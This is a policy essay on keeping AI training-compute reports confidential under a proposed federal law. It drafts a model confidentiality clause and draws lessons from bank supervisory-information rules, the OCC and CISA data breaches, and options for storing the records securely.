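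In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement but found its takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land. xAI had to show that the particular information it would have to disclose qualifies as a trade secret. According to Mondaq, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to claim that compliance would destroy its secrets. Mondaq considers it a stronger argument for xAI that the law covers systems released before it existed, so companies couldn't have planned for disclosure.

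xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May. California's supporters filed their briefs in July. One, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that transparency laws can break technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems and help users make informed decisions. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page written before those briefs were due, expected a decision later in 2026.

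Even if xAI wins, a compute law that requires only confidential reports should be much easier to defend, because information remains a trade secret when a regulator keeps it confidential. A good confidentiality clause therefore helps the law survive a legal challenge as well as protecting the customer. If xAI loses because its claims lack detail, customers will probably have to explain why each data set name is secret instead of claiming that training data in general are secret.

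### A model clause

The following clause is for a US federal law that requires operators to report large training runs and lets the regulator inspect their raw records. The time periods and penalties are judgment calls, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

> (a) A "protected record" is any part of a record obtained or made under this Act that reveals a customer's number of chips, total operations, dates of use, data sources or system design.

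This clause covers inspectors' notes and any new report the regulator later requires, which the state laws' lists might miss. It protects only the sensitive parts of a record, so the operator's name stays public unless it would reveal one of the listed facts. "System design" is meant to include network records and chip measurements that show how a developer splits or builds its model.

> (b) The regulator shall not release a protected record to the public, and section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code, applies to the record. The regulator may make an exception if it finds in writing that the public interest in safety clearly outweighs the harm to the customer. It must first give the operator and the customer 15 working days to object or go to court.

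The clause includes the citation to satisfy Exemption 3. Records are secret by default so that companies know how their information will be treated, but the exception avoids the main fault of the EU's data-center clause. The exception also warns customers from the start that their records could be disclosed, which weakens any later takings claim. The customer gets its own notice because it usually has more to lose than the operator.

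> (c) The regulator shall publish its final findings of violations, the number of reports and inspections each year, and national totals that do not reveal any one customer's use. If a training run passed the reporting threshold, the regulator shall publish that fact when the customer releases the model or one year after the run ends, whichever comes first.

People need these facts to judge whether the law works, and they shouldn't have to sue for them. The delay keeps the notice from revealing an unannounced model. A finding can name the company and the violation without including the company's data recipe.

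> (d) Officials may use a protected record only to enforce this Act, investigate a serious AI incident or prosecute a false report. They may share it for those purposes with a public body that agrees in writing to follow this section. Nothing in this section allows the regulator to withhold a record from Congress.

Operators and customers will know that a report can be used as evidence against them but won't go to tax or antitrust officials, who would have to use their own powers to get the information. This will sometimes slow an unrelated investigation. The written agreement follows the EU's rule for foreign regulators, and bank supervisors have much more experience with such conditions. Courts would still decide whether to seal a record that the regulator files as evidence.

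> (e) Any official, contractor or auditor who knowingly discloses a protected record in violation of this section commits a crime punishable by a fine and up to two years in prison. A customer may sue the United States for losses caused by an unlawful disclosure.

An employee who sends an email to the wrong address is not punished, because the penalty applies only to someone who "knowingly" discloses records, but the customer can recover its losses whether or not the disclosure was knowing. Federal tax law protects taxpayers in a similar way. Covering contractors and auditors matters because they may see more raw records than the regulator's own staff.

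> (f) Any worker at an operator, customer or auditor may give a record to the regulator, its inspector general or a committee of Congress to report a suspected violation. No contract may prevent this, and no employer may punish a worker for it. Filing a report that this Act requires does not breach any contract.

This protects technicians who notice false utilization figures, including contractors' employees. It doesn't cover giving records to the press, because a leaked network log could do lasting harm to an innocent customer. It includes the inspector general and Congress in case the regulator ignores the complaint. The last sentence deals with the problem Martinez found in SB 53.

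> (g) Protection for the number of chips, total operations and dates ends two years after the training run, and protection for everything else ends five years after it. A customer may renew protection for data sources or system design for three years at a time by showing that the information is still secret and valuable. After protection ends, ordinary public-records law applies.

An invoice stays useful to a rival for about two years. Data sources and system design can stay sensitive for longer, but the customer is best placed to prove that and should have to. After protection ends, the regulator could still try to withhold a figure under Exemption 4, so publication isn't automatic.

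## Bank supervision as a precedent for confidential records

The model clause protects facts about customers but not a regulator's opinion of an operator. If an inspector wrote that an operator measured utilization carelessly, the clause would cover the customers' figures in the report, but ordinary public-records law would govern access to the criticism. American bank regulators' rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI) do almost the opposite, mainly protecting what supervisors think of a bank and what the bank tells them in reply.

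### What CSI covers and who controls it

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve divide the state-chartered ones between them. Their examiners read loan files, question managers and write a report. They also rate each bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on factors such as capital and management. The report, the rating, the letters that follow and the agency's internal memos are all confidential supervisory information (CSI).

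The bank receives a copy of the report but can't decide who else sees it. Under the OCC's current rule, the report is government property, and the bank needs permission to show it to almost anyone except its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors. Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Confidential Supervisory Information and FOIA Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes the other two agencies' rules as broadly similar.

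The restriction on disclosure applies even when the report is favorable. If banks with good ratings could advertise them, depositors would assume that the others had bad ones, and nearly every rating would soon be public. The regulator therefore has to decide for all banks whether ratings are disclosed.

The OCC (2026) has proposed excluding a bank's own business records from confidential supervisory information (CSI) if the bank holds them, did not prepare them for a supervisor, and has not included any supervisory feedback in them. A business plan on the bank's computers would normally qualify, so the bank could show it to investors, but the copy it gives its examiner would be CSI. The FDIC proposes a similar exclusion. In *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), Simpson Thacher doubts that either version settles harder cases,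 such as an internal memo about a compliance problem.

By the same test, telemetry stored on an operator's disks would be a business record, and the regulator's copy would be confidential supervisory information (CSI). An engineer's email reporting that inspectors distrust the utilization figures would be CSI wherever it was stored, because it summarizes supervisory feedback.

### Protection from requesters and litigants

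Exemption 8 of FOIA lets an agency withhold material "contained in or related to" examination reports and similar reports on financial institutions. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), a consumer group wanted the results of examinations into whether banks disclosed the cost of credit properly. The D.C. Circuit let the OCC withhold them, although they dealt with consumer protection rather than the banks' solvency. The court thought Congress wanted to prevent frank criticism from causing bank runs and to keep banks cooperating with examiners.

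Exemption 8 is much easier to use than Exemption 4 because the agency doesn't have to show that each line is commercial or that the bank kept it private. The foreseeable-harm test still applies. A compute regulator couldn't use Exemption 8, so the model clause relies on Exemption 3.

In lawsuits, bank regulators rely on the bank examination privilege, which judges developed, because FOIA exemptions don't determine what a party must hand over. The D.C. Circuit set out the privilege's limits in 1992, after shareholders suing a bank had subpoenaed the OCC and the Federal Reserve. The privilege covers the agency's opinions and recommendations and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual material. A judge can still order disclosure of privileged material for good cause, after considering how relevant it is, whether the litigant could get the evidence elsewhere, how serious the case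 is, what part the government played in it, and whether disclosure would make officials timid.

An agency can't strengthen the privilege by writing a stricter rule. When Procter & Gamble sued Bankers Trust over losses on complex financial contracts, the bank refused to produce supervisory documents because Federal Reserve regulations prohibited it. The Sixth Circuit held in *In re Bankers Trust* (1995) that Congress had not authorized the Federal Reserve to tell a party to disobey a discovery order. The OCC now proposes to allow disclosure under a federal court order if the agency has had a chance to object. Under the proposal, only the OCC can waive the privilege, so a bank that shares a report doesn't waive it.

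If courts extended this privilege to a compute regulator, it could cover an inspector's view that an operator's explanation was implausible. It would protect very little of the customer's information, because invoices, network logs and FLOP totals are facts, which the privilege does not cover.

A separate statute protects a bank's own privileged documents, chiefly its lawyers' advice. Anyone who voluntarily shows legal advice to an outsider normally loses the right to withhold it from others, and most federal appeals courts make no exception for showing it to the government. A bank that let an examiner read its lawyers' memo on a doubtful loan product might later have to give that memo to borrowers suing over the product. Congress removed this risk in 2006 with 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), under which a bank that gives information to its supervisor keeps any privilege it could claim against others.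 The statute doesn't settle whether the supervisor can demand privileged documents, and banks' lawyers have argued that it can't.

A compute law should copy this provision. Suppose the developer of the 40,000-chip run asks its lawyers whether two linked jobs count as one run, and gives their memo to the regulator to explain why it reported them separately. Without the provision, a publisher suing the developer over copyright could argue that the developer had waived its privilege. The protection should also cover privileged files an inspector finds on the operator's disks, since the customer never chose to hand those over.

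### Whether secrecy makes banks candid

The main argument for protecting confidential supervisory information (CSI) is that banks tell examiners more when nobody else will hear it. The OCC also warns that poorly controlled disclosure could drive away a bank's customers and investors, possibly causing a run, and that examiners would hesitate to criticize banks if this could happen. The argument about candor seems right for things examiners wouldn't find in the files, such as a manager's private doubts about a new line of business. It is less convincing for loan records, which the bank has to produce regardless.

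Direct evidence is scarce, because American examiners have never worked in public. The closest comparison is probably bank stress tests. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published how much each of 19 large banks could lose if the recession got worse. The results reassured investors, even though naming the banks had looked risky, and the Federal Reserve has published results for named banks in many later tests. However, stress test results are calculated from data, so their publication doesn't show that agencies could safely publish what a bank's managers admitted in a meeting.

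Critics object that CSI rules also hide supervisors' mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this in April, when the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision and many of the underlying documents. The review found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did see. Secrecy also had not prevented a run, in which depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

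In an earlier case, the evidence came from a leak. In 2014, ProPublica and *This American Life* published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the New York Fed, had secretly made while working there. On them, some of her colleagues sounded reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. A public-records request would almost certainly not have produced the recordings.

Publishing supervisors' findings about Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 might only have brought the run forward. That is a good reason to delay publication, but not to keep findings secret for decades. The Federal Reserve chose to publish because the bank had collapsed. If a badly supervised bank survives, outsiders may never learn how poor the supervision was. The OCC accepts part of this criticism, writing that its current rules generally give confidentiality too much weight and hinder accountability by limiting what the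 public can learn about supervision.

### The proposals of 2026

Banks also wanted to show confidential supervisory information (CSI) to business partners without asking permission each time. In January 2026, groups representing community banks and financial technology companies urged all three agencies to change their rules (American Fintech Council's *AFC and IBCA Letter on Confidential Supervisory Information Reform* (2026)). The FDIC's board approved a proposal on June 25, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). The FDIC published it as *Disclosure of Information* (2026), and the OCC announced its own proposal on August 3.

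| | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a bank may tell without prior approval | Affiliates; outside lawyers, accountants and auditors; majority shareholders; service providers; people offered a senior executive post; up to three possible merger partners in five years | Affiliates; US-incorporated service providers; candidates for a senior executive post, one at a time; up to three possible merger partners per deal, with their US-based lawyers and consultants; nonprofits that combine banks' data or represent banks |
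| For what purpose | The bank's business | Effective supervision |
| Sharing with other agencies | The FDIC shares the information itself if it finds good cause | The bank gives the OCC 15 days' notice before telling the Federal Reserve or FDIC, and 30 days before telling another federal agency; the OCC can object |
| Records at least 25 years old | The bank may release them unless the FDIC tells it otherwise, subject to privacy and trade-secret law | The OCC releases them on request unless an exemption applies and there is good cause to withhold |
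| Criminal penalties | No similar change | Removes the reference to 18 U.S.C. § 641 |

Most recipients outside the bank's corporate family would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the OCC could enforce in court. The OCC would also require service providers to accept its regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this requirement to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors.

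Section 641 makes it a crime to steal government property. The OCC says mentioning it has discouraged lawful disclosures, and that recent court decisions cast doubt on when prosecutors could use it. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), for example, the Second Circuit held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not property or a "thing of value" under the statute. The OCC could still refer a leak to prosecutors but would expect to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances". Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) notes that civil and administrative penalties would remain, and that trading on the information could still be illegal. A compute law that relied on section 641 to punish leaks would have the same weakness, so the model clause is right to create its own offense.

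Neither proposal appears to be final as of early December 2026. Both comment periods ended on October 5, after the FDIC extended its deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). The community bankers' association had lobbied for the FDIC's change and welcomed it (ICBA, 2026).

State regulators were more cautious. In *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a comment letter to the FDIC, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) supported easier sharing but wanted banks to log every disclosure they make without approval. The logs would help the agencies trace leaks and see how banks interpret a "business need to know". CSBS also asked the FDIC to limit the exception for service providers to American companies, and to state clearly that the rule doesn't release state regulators' information, which often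 appears in joint reports.

### The EU's narrower secrecy

Financial supervisors in the EU have a duty of professional secrecy, but the Court of Justice has interpreted it more narrowly than American agencies interpret the scope of confidential supervisory information (CSI). Ewald Baumeister was one of the investors harmed by Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German firm that ran a pyramid scheme and became insolvent in 2005. He asked BaFin, the German financial regulator, for documents from its file on the firm, and BaFin refused.

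In *Baumeister* (C-15/16), decided in June 2018, the EU Court of Justice held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not public and releasing it would be likely to harm the company that supplied it, a third party, or the supervisory system. Officials must judge this when they consider a disclosure request, regardless of how the information was labeled earlier. The Court also presumed that business secrets are no longer secret after five years, unless the company shows that they are still essential to its own or a third party's commercial position. This presumption doesn't apply to information that officials withhold to protect supervision itself.

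Five years suits workload records far better than the 25 years in the American proposals, because a chip count would be of only historical interest after 25 years. The model clause already uses five years for data sources and system design.

### What a compute regulator could borrow

Bank supervision depends on trust built through long acquaintance. The OCC assigns examiners full time to the largest banks, and many of them work in the banks' offices. A manager who misleads an examiner has to deal with the same person next month, and the bank may later need the agency's approval for a merger. Examiners can also read the most sensitive papers on site. In a July 2026 statement on exam data, the agencies promised to do this more often (Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*), a year after the OCC disclosed a breach of its email. A new compute regulator that received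 two reports a year and made a few visits would not gain this kind of trust by copying the confidentiality rules.

Some cloud companies have a little experience with bank examiners. The Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine companies that provide services to banks, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners inspected an Amazon site in Virginia in April 2019. But these examinations concern the safety of banks' systems, not what an AI developer is training.

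A compute regulator would still need some candor from operators. If an operator discovered that its meters had undercounted for a month, or suspected that a customer was splitting a training run, the regulator might never find out unless the operator volunteered the information. The model clause could therefore also protect an operator's written explanations and the regulator's draft findings until the regulator reaches a final decision. The regulator would then publish any violation, just as bank regulators must generally publish their final enforcement orders.

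Bank runs have no real equivalent in compute. A developer halfway through a 90-day training run can't move its work from 40,000 chips to another operator in an afternoon. An operator should therefore be free to publish the regulator's findings about its own conduct, once it has removed customers' information and fixed any security weakness the findings describe. If operators with good findings advertised them, customers would become suspicious of operators that published nothing. That suspicion would be a problem in banking, but in compute it would help developers choose an operator that looks after their records.

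The largest difference between bank and compute records is whose secrets they contain. A bank's examination report is mostly about the bank, so the agencies can reasonably let the bank share it with companies whose interests match its own. The OCC would not require a confidentiality agreement for affiliates because it considers their interests so closely aligned with the bank's. The same rule would seriously harm some customers of compute operators. If an inspector's report contained a developer's FLOP total and network settings, the operator could pass it to a sister company that builds competing models. The exceptions for merger partners and service providers could also reveal a customer's secrets to a rival.

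The exclusion for business records causes a similar problem. A bank can show its business plan to investors because the plan is its own secret. An operator's job history is also a business record, but much of it is effectively someone else's secret. A compute law can leave such records outside the rules on supervisory information only if something else, such as a contract or statute, stops the operator from sharing them.

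A separate law, the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, protects bank customers' information. Congress passed it after *Miller* left bank records without constitutional protection. An agency that obtains a customer's records under the act and passes them to another agency must usually certify in writing that the records are relevant to a law-enforcement inquiry, and notify the customer within 14 days. The act covers only individuals and small partnerships and largely exempts ordinary supervision, so it would not help an AI company. But its notice requirement would fit well in part (d) of the model clause, which lets the regulator share a customer's records with other public bodies without telling the customer.

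The OCC's 30-day notice period is also worth borrowing. If tax officials asked an operator for an inspector's report, the operator would notify both the regulator and the customer, and either could object before the operator answered. The bank proposals let the agency sue to enforce confidentiality agreements. In compute, the customer should be able to sue as well, since it would suffer most of the loss from a breach.

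### Showing a customer the findings about its own run

Suppose an inspector reviews the operator's records of the 40,000-chip run and sends the operator a report with four findings:

1. The chips averaged 46% of their peak speed, not the 40% that the operator had assumed. The run therefore used about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, not 1.2 × 10^26.
2. For three weeks, some of the operator's own model builders could open the customer's job history.
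3. The customer may have continued the run at a second operator without reporting it, and the regulator is investigating.
4. The operator made the same utilization error for another customer, whose corrected total is now above the reporting threshold.

If the developer asks to see the report, an operator bound by a direct copy of the OCC's proposal would have to refuse or ask permission, because customers are not one of the six groups on the OCC's list and its definition of a service provider expressly excludes them.

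The FDIC examines some of the companies that provide technology to banks. Under its proposal, such a company could show confidential information to the banks it serves without asking first, if it had a business reason and the bank signed a confidentiality agreement. This is a closer parallel because the bank is the technology company's customer, much as the developer is the operator's. The proposal does not include banks that are only considering a contract, but the FDIC asks whether it should.

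The FDIC's approach is better for compute. The developer needs the first finding to correct its own filings, and it may be the only party able to spot a mistake in that finding, such as the inspector counting a test job as part of the run. It needs the second finding to work out what a competitor may have learned. The fourth finding is about someone else, so the operator has to remove it.

The third finding is difficult to disclose because a developer that knew about the investigation could delete evidence at the second operator. The regulator should be able to withhold this finding temporarily, but not indefinitely, since the developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a separate model that happened to start training the same week.

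The model clause could deal with this in one more part:

> (h) An operator may show a customer any finding about that customer's workload after giving the regulator 15 days' notice. The regulator may delay the disclosure for up to 180 days if it finds in writing that disclosure would obstruct an investigation, and for longer only with a court's approval. Before disclosing a finding, the operator shall remove protected records about other customers.

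An operator has little reason to volunteer the second finding, which is embarrassing and could lead to a lawsuit. The regulator should therefore send such findings directly to the customer. The customer wouldn't need to sign anything to see facts about its own run, but it should agree to keep the details of the operator's security weakness private until the operator has fixed it.

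## Where to keep the records and the risk of a breach

Confidentiality rules restrain only people who intend to obey them or fear punishment, and a hacker abroad may do neither. But a hacker can steal a record only from a place that holds it, so a compute law also has to specify where each record is kept and how many copies may exist.

### The break-in at the OCC

In May 2023 an intruder gained access to staff mailboxes at the OCC through a service account (one used by software instead of a person) with administrator powers. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025) reported in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* that the intruder could read roughly 150,000 emails in about 103 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors.

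The intrusion lasted 21 months, and the OCC learned of it from Microsoft. On February 11, 2025, a Microsoft security team told the agency that the service account was interacting oddly with staff mailboxes, which Microsoft hosted in its cloud. The team had traced the logins to a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location. The OCC confirmed the break-in and disabled the account the next day, according to the OCC's (2025) letter to banks' chief executives.

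The OCC announced the incident on February 26 but mentioned only a limited number of affected accounts. In April, after staff and contractors had read many of the messages, it told Congress that the messages included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. In a news release (OCC, 2025), its acting head, Rodney Hood, promised to fix the "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" behind the breach. Nobody had publicly identified the intruder by then.

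Many banks learned from the press how serious the breach was, Sagalow (2025) reported. JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Banking Dive cites a report that Bank of America also paused electronic sharing, but The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that it switched to more secure channels. Citigroup carried on as before, possibly because it had never emailed classified information to the agency or because it was under a stricter OCC order than the other banks.

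OCC examiners working inside the banks kept the access they needed, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*. Reading records on-site was therefore more reliable than electronic transfer once the banks stopped trusting the regulator's computers.

A compute regulator that rented its email or storage from Microsoft, Amazon or Google would be keeping records about one operator's customers on a competing operator's machines. At the least, it should encrypt the records and hold the keys itself.

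### The chemical-facility security tool

A compute regulator's database would look something like the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where thousands of American companies filed sensitive reports. The tool served a program meant to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals. Sites that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report what they held and how they stored it. High-risk sites also filed security plans and assessments of their weak points.

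The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the US government on hacking, ran the tool. On January 19, 2024, it ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Between January 23 and 26, an intruder broke into the tool through its Ivanti device and installed a program for running commands remotely. CISA took the system offline on January 26, after outsiders warned it.

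In a letter to the companies that June, CISA (2024) reported no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or got beyond the device. But in an earlier notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025) later released, CISA said it could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence" because the old system recorded so little of what happened inside it. The tool held personal details of 506,191 people whom the sites had submitted for terrorism checks.

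CISA had encrypted the data, but it found copies of the encryption keys in the same system. It believes the system's design hid the keys from the intruder. Even if that is right, encryption protects little when the keys are stored in the same system as the data, because an intruder who gets far enough can find them.

The companies had submitted this material from June 2007 to July 2023, when Congress let the program's legal authority lapse and the program could no longer enforce its rules. Six months later, the tool still held up to 16 years of submissions.

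### What a second copy adds to the risk

Suppose five compute operators each face a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes all their workload records. A regulator that holds copies of all these records faces the same chance. Assume for now that the breaches are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely.

Without the regulator's copies, the expected number of operators whose records leak is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 a year, or one every ten years. With the copies, each operator's records can leak from two places. The chance of a leak from at least one of them is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% a year, so the expected number roughly doubles, to 0.20.

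The copies have a far larger effect on the chance that all five operators' records leak in the same year. They raise it from 0.02⁵, or about one in 300 million, to about 2%, because a thief then needs only one successful break-in, at the regulator. The regulator would be an obvious target for a foreign state that wanted to know how every large American developer trains its models.

It is a strong assumption that breaches at different organizations are independent, because large organizations often run the same software. In June 2026 hackers broke into the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which US state insurance regulators use to collect insurers' filings. They used a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software that let them into more than 100 organizations before Oracle issued a fix, according to SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft*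 (2026). Compute operators also share suppliers of chips, network switches and management software.

Suppose half of the 2% comes from a shared flaw. The flaw then has a 1% chance each year of exposing all five operators and the regulator together, and the rest of each one's risk is still independent.

| In one year | Independent breaches: operators only | Independent breaches: with regulator's copies | Shared flaw: operators only | Shared flaw: with regulator's copies |
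|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of operators whose records leak | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance that at least one operator's records leak | 9.6% | 11.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Chance that all five operators' records leak | About 1 in 300 million | 2% | 1% | 2% |

With a shared flaw, the copies only double the chance of the worst outcome and raise the expected number by half. The case against a central store is therefore weaker than the figures that assume independence suggest, but it still has some weight.

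The 2% risk for the regulator is also a guess. A single store of all five operators' records is a more attractive target than any one operator's records, and government agencies often have older systems and smaller security budgets than Amazon or Google. If the regulator's risk were 5% and the breaches were independent, the expected number would be about 0.35, more than three times the figure without copies.

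These calculations don't account for how much each leak reveals. A breach at a regulator that holds only half-yearly totals can still affect every operator, but the thief would learn much less.

The insurance breach also shows that companies can't protect their data just by sending it securely. KBRA, a credit-rating agency, had to send the association unpublished ratings. It sent them securely, but the thieves took them from the association's systems and uploaded them to a site for stolen data. A central store can give quick answers only while companies keep sending it data, and the rating feeds stopped after the breach. The association had to base its second-quarter work on ratings from June 17, according to the NAIC (2026).

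### Four ways to store the records

With a central government store, operators send their raw records to the regulator, whose staff can search them within minutes. Only this one of the four arrangements lets an analyst easily compare several operators' detailed records, for example to find a training run that a developer has split between them.

If operators keep the records and inspectors read them on site, nobody makes a second copy. But answering a question may take days, because someone has to travel and find the right log. A secure connection to the operator's own system could cut this to hours.

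A third-party custodian, such as a specialist archive company, would hold copies for both sides, so the operator could not alter the records. If the custodian can read them, however, the breach risk is calculated the same way as for a central government store, using the custodian's 2% in place of the regulator's.

The fourth arrangement also uses a store outside the operator's control, but the operator encrypts the records first and splits the key among several holders. Suppose that the regulator, the customer and an independent custodian each hold a share, and that any two shares are enough to rebuild the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. The operator picks a random number a and gives holder number i the share

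k + i × a

where k is the key. If k is 1,234 and a is 166, the three shares are 1,400, 1,566 and 1,732. The first and third holders can subtract their shares to get 332, halve that to get 166, and take 166 from 1,400 to recover 1,234. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

A thief would need the encrypted files and two of the shares. If each holder independently faces a 2% yearly chance of a breach, the chance that at least two lose their shares in the same year is about 0.12%. If the shares never change, however, a thief can collect them over several years, and the chance that at least two leak over ten years is about 9%. Replacing all the shares every year, so that old shares don't work with new ones, lowers the ten-year risk to about 1.2%.

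The regulator can open a record quickly if the customer consents. If the customer refuses, the regulator has to persuade the custodian that it has met the legal conditions, which could take hours or days. The regulator also can't search the encrypted records for something it doesn't yet suspect. An operator could hand out shares that don't work, so the holders should test them by opening the records from a few randomly chosen days.

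The times in this comparison are rough judgments.

| Arrangement | Who can read the records | Who can steal them | How fast the regulator gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government store | The operator's staff and any official with access | Hackers or insiders at the regulator, who can take every operator's records at once; hackers or insiders at each operator | Minutes |
| Operator keeps them, inspectors read on site | The operator's staff, and inspectors during a visit | Hackers or insiders at an operator, usually one operator at a time | Days, or hours over a secure connection |
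| Third-party custodian | The operator's and custodian's staff, and officials on request | Hackers or insiders at the custodian, who can take everything at once; hackers or insiders at each operator | Hours to a day |
| Encrypted store with split keys | The operator's staff, until it deletes its own copy; any two key holders together | Someone who takes the files and two shares; hackers or insiders at the operator, until it deletes its own copy | Hours to days |

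For routine oversight, on-site reading is the best of these, because a regulator that receives half-yearly totals rarely needs raw records within minutes. Split keys are better for a backup of records that investigators might need years later. The operator can then delete its own readable copy sooner, leaving less for a thief to steal from the operator.

### What bank regulators now do

American bank regulators have moved toward reading records on site since the OCC breach. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (July 2026) sets out a joint approach to "highly sensitive information", such as network diagrams, detailed results of hacking tests and succession plans.

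A bank tells its examiners which of the requested documents it considers highly sensitive. The examiners decide whether they agree, and the bank can appeal to its main regulator if it objects. If a document qualifies, the agencies will consider reading it at the bank, viewing it on the bank's own systems, or accepting a redacted version or a summary. Examiners can still take a copy if they need one for the official record and their superiors approve.

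The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a serious breach within 72 hours, though banks cannot enforce this promise in court. The Federal Reserve's press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), counts the 72 hours from discovery. But under the statement itself, they start only when the agency has reason to believe a breach occurred and has worked out which banks it affected. In the OCC case, the agency was still studying the stolen emails two months after it found the intruder, so the 72 hours might not have started by then.

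Banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that it happened, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, wants to go further. Its *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that firms keep sensitive files on their own systems and let officials view them there, through software that records each view and restricts copying. If a firm has to send a file, it should send only an excerpt or a screenshot where possible. Before the firm sends anything, both sides should agree in writing where the regulator will store it, who may open it, and when and how the regulator will dispose of it.

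An operator could adopt nearly all of this for workload records, but some of SIFMA's other requests would make supervision harder. SIFMA thinks firms should not hand over the locations of their data centers if that would create serious risks, but a compute regulator can't inspect chips without knowing where they are. And if an operator's software records every page an inspector opens, the operator can tell which customer is under investigation and might warn it. Inspectors should therefore request more records than they need to read, and keep their searches on a device the operator doesn't control.

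### Limiting what a thief can find

Even if the regulator reads records on site, it will hold some totals, reports and inspectors' notes. It should delete what it no longer needs, because the chance of a leak grows the longer it keeps a copy. If a copy has a 2% chance of leaking each year, the chance is about 4% over two years and 18% over ten. Keeping records longer also makes each breach worse. If a store holds 16 years of submissions, as the chemical tool did, one break-in can expose eight times as many years of records as it would under a two-year limit.

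The limits should differ by record and by who holds it. These are reasonable starting points:

| Record | Holder | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for customers far below the reporting threshold | Regulator | One year after the period they cover |
| Totals and dates for reported runs | Regulator | No deadline |
| Inspectors' copies and notes | Regulator | When the case and any appeal are over |
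| Network flow records and high-frequency chip measurements | Operator | 90 days after the job ends |
| Routine chip telemetry | Operator | One year after the job ends |
| Job history and access logs | Operator | Three years after the job ends, then only in a split-key store |

Totals and dates for reported runs need no deletion deadline because they lose their protection after two years under part (g) of the model clause. A thief would gain little from them after that, while deleting them would permanently keep them from the public. Network records have the shortest limit because they are very revealing and few investigators will need them. The regulator should be able to order an operator to keep particular records longer, such as after an incident.

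A federal agency generally can't delete its records without a disposal schedule approved by the National Archives, so the regulator should get one approved before it collects anything.

Limits on staff access are just as important, and agencies tend to neglect them. The Federal Reserve keeps its examination files in a system called OASIS, which about 2,500 of its employees could use in July 2025. VanHuysen (2026), in *Results of Scoping of the Evaluation of the Board's Practices and Controls*, found that examiners of the eight most important institutions could see files on 173 others, and examiners of those 173 could see files on the eight, whether or not they needed them. OASIS lets teams put the most sensitive files in restricted folders, but teams had created them for only 7% of the examinations and other reviews VanHuysen counted.

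Staff told VanHuysen that open access let them get information quickly and helped them treat similar banks consistently. These benefits are real, and some examiners do compare many banks at once, but that doesn't justify giving everyone access to everything. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a person with access to files unrelated to their duties caused a breach in 2023 that affected about 256,000 consumers and 46 institutions. The Federal Reserve has accepted VanHuysen's recommendations and expects to finish restricting access by June 2027.

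Some insiders secretly work for another party. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* says that in July 2026 a former senior adviser at the Federal Reserve was sentenced to 38 months in prison for lying to investigators about sharing restricted information with Chinese intelligence operatives. Foreign intelligence services would have similar reasons to recruit a compute regulator's staff. Each inspector should have access only to the records of their assigned operators, and only for the length of the assignment. No single administrator's account should be able to open every record. Staff should also keep workload records out of email, where copies accumulate and are rarely deleted.

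Access logs are useful only if someone reviews them. An alarm for any account that opens far more files than its job requires might have caught the OCC intruder in weeks. The regulator should keep the logs on a separate system, so that an intruder can't erase them and the agency can later establish what the intruder took. CISA couldn't establish this after the break-in to the chemical tool, and its letter to the companies came almost five months later.

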